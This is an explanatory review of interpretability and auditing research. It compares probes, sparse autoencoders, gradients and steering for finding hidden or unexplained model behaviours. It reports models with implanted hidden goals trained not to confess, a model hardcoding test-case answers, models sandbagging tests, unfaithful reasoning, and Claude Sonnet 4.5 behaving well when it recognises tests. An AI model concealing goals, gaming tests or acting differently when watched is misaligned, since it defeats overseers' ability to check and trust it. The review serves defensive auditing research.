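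Planted hints test only one possible cause, which the researcher already knows. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts (2026) on training models to explain themselves faithfully, in which one method improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary test questions. When they ran their own pipeline on models that write out their reasoning, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from that reasoning, including cases where the reasoning was unfaithful. These cases show that unfaithful reasoning occurs in ordinary use, but not how common it is.

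A model may depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is unfaithful, for example because it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word directions, Sonnet's accuracy on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. They suggest that writing the steps down means the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

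Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own answers. The models got better at this, including on planted hints, which the training had not included. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. A full explanation is harder to check directly than a yes-or-no prediction, which a person can test by making the edit.

### Which of these regularities resemble physical laws?

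The closest match to a physical law comes from a symmetry. If a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, when training takes very small steps and the loss depends only on the output, the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant. This is true for any data and any task, much as energy is conserved in any material. Ordinary training takes larger steps, which make the difference drift slightly. Knowing this difference is almost no help in predicting what the network will do.

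The limit on sharpness also follows from a general argument, but a training method that chose its steps differently could have a different limit.

Scaling laws are less secure. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of planetary motion, which Kepler found by observation long before Newton explained them. Their general form has appeared in many kinds of network and over an enormous range of sizes, which suggests that it doesn't depend on fine details. The constants do depend on details such as the quality of the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study which found that the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. In Haavelmo's terms, the form seems to be much more autonomous than the constants. A developer who changes the data or the training method needs to measure the constants again, and needs to be even more cautious with the formulas for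 particular tasks.

Nobody yet knows how general the J-space is. Gurnee and colleagues found it in several sizes of Claude, including a model that had not yet been trained to be an assistant. They don't know whether small models have it or when it forms. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to a different design, in which activations pass through the same layers repeatedly. Finding the J-space in networks with other designs and training data would make it seem less likely to be peculiar to one family of models.

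The effects of prompt edits generalize the least. Renaming two numbers corrected Gemma's mistake, but another model might not make that mistake, and a later version of Gemma might make a different one.

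## Which level works better when both are tried on the same network?

A method can look useful only because nobody tried anything simpler on the same problem. A fair test compares several methods on the same network and task, including the simplest one that might work. Researchers have run several such tests since early 2025.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

A probe normally reads a property from a network's raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better when they read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. If those features are close to the network's own concepts, a probe that uses them should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels.

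They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a front-page headline or a grammatical sentence, and recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Their sparse-autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard ways of classifying raw activations. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

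To imitate someone with a practical problem, the researchers chose whichever method did best on a set of validation examples, then tested it on new ones. They did this with and without sparse-autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of training data, these probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them made the average result slightly worse. This can happen because an extra option sometimes scores best on the validation examples by luck.

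The probes also brought no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, with one class making up only 5% of the data, or with up to half of the labels wrong. They tended to do worse when the texts changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French translations. It was labeled as a feature for living rooms, but it responded mainly to the English words.

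In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this by letting those probes use every token in a text instead of only the last one, which raised their share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers gave them a good way to use the whole text too, the sparse-autoencoder probes' share fell to 8.7%.

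The features did better in one small case. In a sample of 1,000 sentences from a well-known grammar dataset, a quarter of the labels differed from those chosen by a vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, perhaps because the feature wasn't fitted to the faulty labels. Both methods could reveal that the labels were faulty.

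Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, blame the way autoencoders learn their dictionaries, not the idea of splitting activations into a few features. If a network stores a million concepts and 100 are active at once, theory suggests that a linear probe needs about 20,000 dimensions to recover them, while a method that searches for the few active concepts needs about 920. A typical language model has 4,096. In artificial data, such a search recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but not with an autoencoder's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were wrong. On real activations from a very small model (70 million parameters), a search with a better dictionary beat probes that used the raw activations.

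For now, ordinary probes are hard to beat. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of monitoring AI agents as they use tools, compared ordinary probes, which read raw activations, with probes that read sparse autoencoder features. On new data from two models with 20 and 27 billion parameters, the ordinary probes predicted better on every measure. The study still uses sparse autoencoders in its main system, because an inspector can see which features raised an alarm.

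### Searching for a hidden behaviour

A probe finds only what its maker chose to look for, and an auditor may not know what is wrong with a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find its hidden objective. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment does not show how much studying the model's internals contributed. Four teams are also too few to separate the effects of access and skill.

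People cannot play such a game twice, because they know the answer the second time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Some copies learned a behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess. Some copies only imitated answers that kept the behaviour hidden, while others were also penalised for confessing. With two ways of learning and two ways of hiding, there were four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

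The investigator could always chat with the model, and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each attempt, the investigator made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
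| Choose the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Read transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns all the results. The three best tools are therefore black-box methods. They work partly because a model trained to be discreet as an assistant may be less discreet in other roles. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator made it write the user's messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool and a helper, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models trained only to imitate discreet answers, while none of the white-box tools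 helped.

White-box tools helped only on some models. Among models trained only to imitate discreet answers, five white-box tools raised success on average from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned the behaviour from documents, but left it at about 34% when they had learned it from conversations. On models that were also penalised for confessing, the white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The best black-box tool still found the behaviour in 82.6% of attempts on the penalised models that had learned it from documents. On the penalised models that had learned it from conversations, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points.

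A tool can also produce good evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might do more with the same output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

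Black-box access is not always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, in which teams without access to the internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### When a model's explanation is missing or false

A white-box tool can seem to help only because it prompts the investigator to ask a better question. To rule this out, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) controlled what a model would reveal about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each case had ten fields, such as price and colour, and the rule used one to four of them. One third of the models learned to explain their real rule, one third learned to give a false one based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

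An AI observer received ten of a model's decisions and the output of at most one tool on the same ten cases. It then had to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases.

| What the observer had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
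| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully; otherwise, gradients helped but the more elaborate tools did not. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add. If a tool's output gives the observer I nats (about 1.44 bits each) of new information about the decision, accuracy can rise by at most √(I/2). A truthful explanation that gives the whole rule makes I zero, so no tool can improve on it. An I of 0.005 would allow a gain of five percentage points, about as much as relevance patching achieved.

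Gradients suit this task because they measure how much a small change in each field would shift the model from "yes" towards "no". In one set of tests, whether the rule used a field accounted for about 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching. It accounted for 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into words. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens mostly showed what the model had read. The sparse autoencoder's scores did no better than chance at separating the fields the rule used from the others.

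A tool helped more when the observer had less information. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching added about 10 points. An AI research agent then worked for 25 hours to improve on it, and its best combination of methods added only another one or two points.

Knowing the form of the rule helped almost as much as having the gradients. The rules were all decision trees, which check one field after another. A simple program took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten decisions. Without using anything from inside the model, it scored 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with a false one. An auditor of a commercial model would know neither the form of the rule nor have ten neatly labelled fields.

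### Behaviours that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that models had learned in ordinary training. The behaviours came from the automated investigations that found, for example, that the names "max" and "min" made Gemma-3-27B misdescribe a line of code. From the results, they wrote 1,294 claims that a certain edit to a prompt would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

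With the conversation alone, its AUC was 0.814. Three tools that read activations left it about the same:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, gave 0.810.
- A natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, gave 0.808.
- A sparse autoencoder gave 0.812.

GPT-5.5 gained nothing from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the descriptions, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

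The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where it did. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions were full of famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Opus had leaned towards the right answer when it had only the conversation.

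Defenders of such tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues checked the four cases that the developers of the natural-language autoencoder had published. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models, which named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, though, and a hypothesis may seem easier to guess once someone has described the behaviour clearly.

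The test also left out the strongest white-box methods. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools to read activations but not change them, because changing them could come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The experiments that swapped Texas for California, or "spider" for "ant", relied on changing activations.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

The sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle had helped in at least some tests on planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour leaves an unusual trace. If a developer trains a model to keep a secret word, that word may be active inside the model even when nothing in the prompt relates to it, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. When Gemma misread "max", the cause was already in the prompt, along with everything else the model was processing.

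How a behaviour was planted also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the models showed the behaviour about equally often when triggered. Auditors using only the models' ordinary outputs found little, so the researchers could compare what four white-box tools added.

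The tools' success still varied widely between training methods, but only one method produced models that were consistently easier or harder to read. In that method, the researchers worked the behaviour into the data that the model's original developers had used, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally. These models were often among the hardest to read, though models that learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers were usually harder still. These results suggest that many published tests overstate how well white-box tools work.

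But damage from training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. The models' chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and they scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning was. Retraining them with a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, repaired much of this damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most.

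Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 models from the second suite. The logit lens revealed more in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of Pando's negative results may therefore not apply to healthy models, although the correlation doesn't prove that the damage hid the behaviour, since the training method could have affected both. Researchers therefore can't correct these tests by assuming that planted behaviours are always easier to find.

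### Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises its tests

Auditors need white-box tools most when nobody has planted the answer and the model's behaviour can't be trusted. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. On tests designed to tempt models into misbehaving, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

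Anthropic's researchers contrasted prompts, as in representation engineering, to look for a direction in the activations that represented this recognition. They then subtracted the direction as a steering vector while the model took the tests, and misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

Running more tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. If a model misbehaves in 8% of the situations it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests, a million situations it classifies as tests will show no misbehaviour. The score accurately describes the model's behaviour in tests, but it isn't valid outside them. Lucas's objection to economic forecasts applies here.

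The remedy required only a concept to look for, some pairs of prompts and the ability to change activations. The researchers did not need to know how Sonnet detected a test or how that affected its decisions. A black-box alternative would be to write tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, but that gets harder as models improve.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet misbehaves in real use. Subtracting a vector may leave some recognition in place, which would make the figure too low, or disturb something unrelated, such as the model's judgement about right and wrong, which would make it too high. Subtracting other vectors of the same length can help separate these effects, because a general disturbance should raise misbehaviour then too. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers hedge when they report such findings because they have no known answer to check the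 findings against.

### Google DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was also senior author of Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of probes. The team thought progress towards complete explanations had been disappointing, and researchers without a practical task could easily convince themselves that they understood more than they did. It also noted that current models already behave in ways worth investigating directly.

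The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a task whose result it can check. Its rule is to try the simplest method first. A researcher who wants to know why a model did something strange starts by reading the model's written reasoning and varying the prompt, then tries a probe or a steering vector, and builds something more elaborate only if these fail. The Sonnet 4.5 case was one of the team's main examples. The team still uses white-box methods, such as steering.

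Researchers who still want a full understanding reply that the uses of basic research are rarely clear in advance. A team that had to justify each step by an immediate gain might never reach the methods that matter most. The history of imatinib supports this view, because chemists could design the drug only after earlier research into the cause of the disease. Steering vectors also depend on earlier research, pursued partly out of curiosity, which found that networks often represent a property as a direction. Full understanding might also be the only way to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one that behaves identically in every test anyone can devise.

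This is a good argument for funding some basic research, but it doesn't help in choosing which research to fund. People remember the curiosity-driven work that proved useful and forget most of the rest. A checkable task doesn't have to be an immediate application, either. Checking whether sparse-autoencoder features make better probes is a fair test of whether they are the network's own concepts, although Kantamneni and colleagues admit that even the true concepts might bring only a small advantage.

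The comparisons published since then mostly favour trying simple methods first. In Pando, gradients did better than circuit tracing, and in AuditBench the best tools needed no access to the model's internals. But more ambitious research, into how a model makes information available to its different processes, also produced a useful tool, Anthropic's Jacobian lens. The lens revealed signs that a model recognised it was being tested, and removing them sometimes made the model misbehave. Steering did the same with Sonnet 4.5, but with the lens nobody had to choose test recognition in advance as the concept to look for.

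The lens is itself a fairly simple method. Szablewski and colleagues also tried it, along with three other tools, on their planted behaviours, and the success of all four depended on the training method. These comparisons don't test the lens against an ordinary steering vector on a behaviour that nobody planted.
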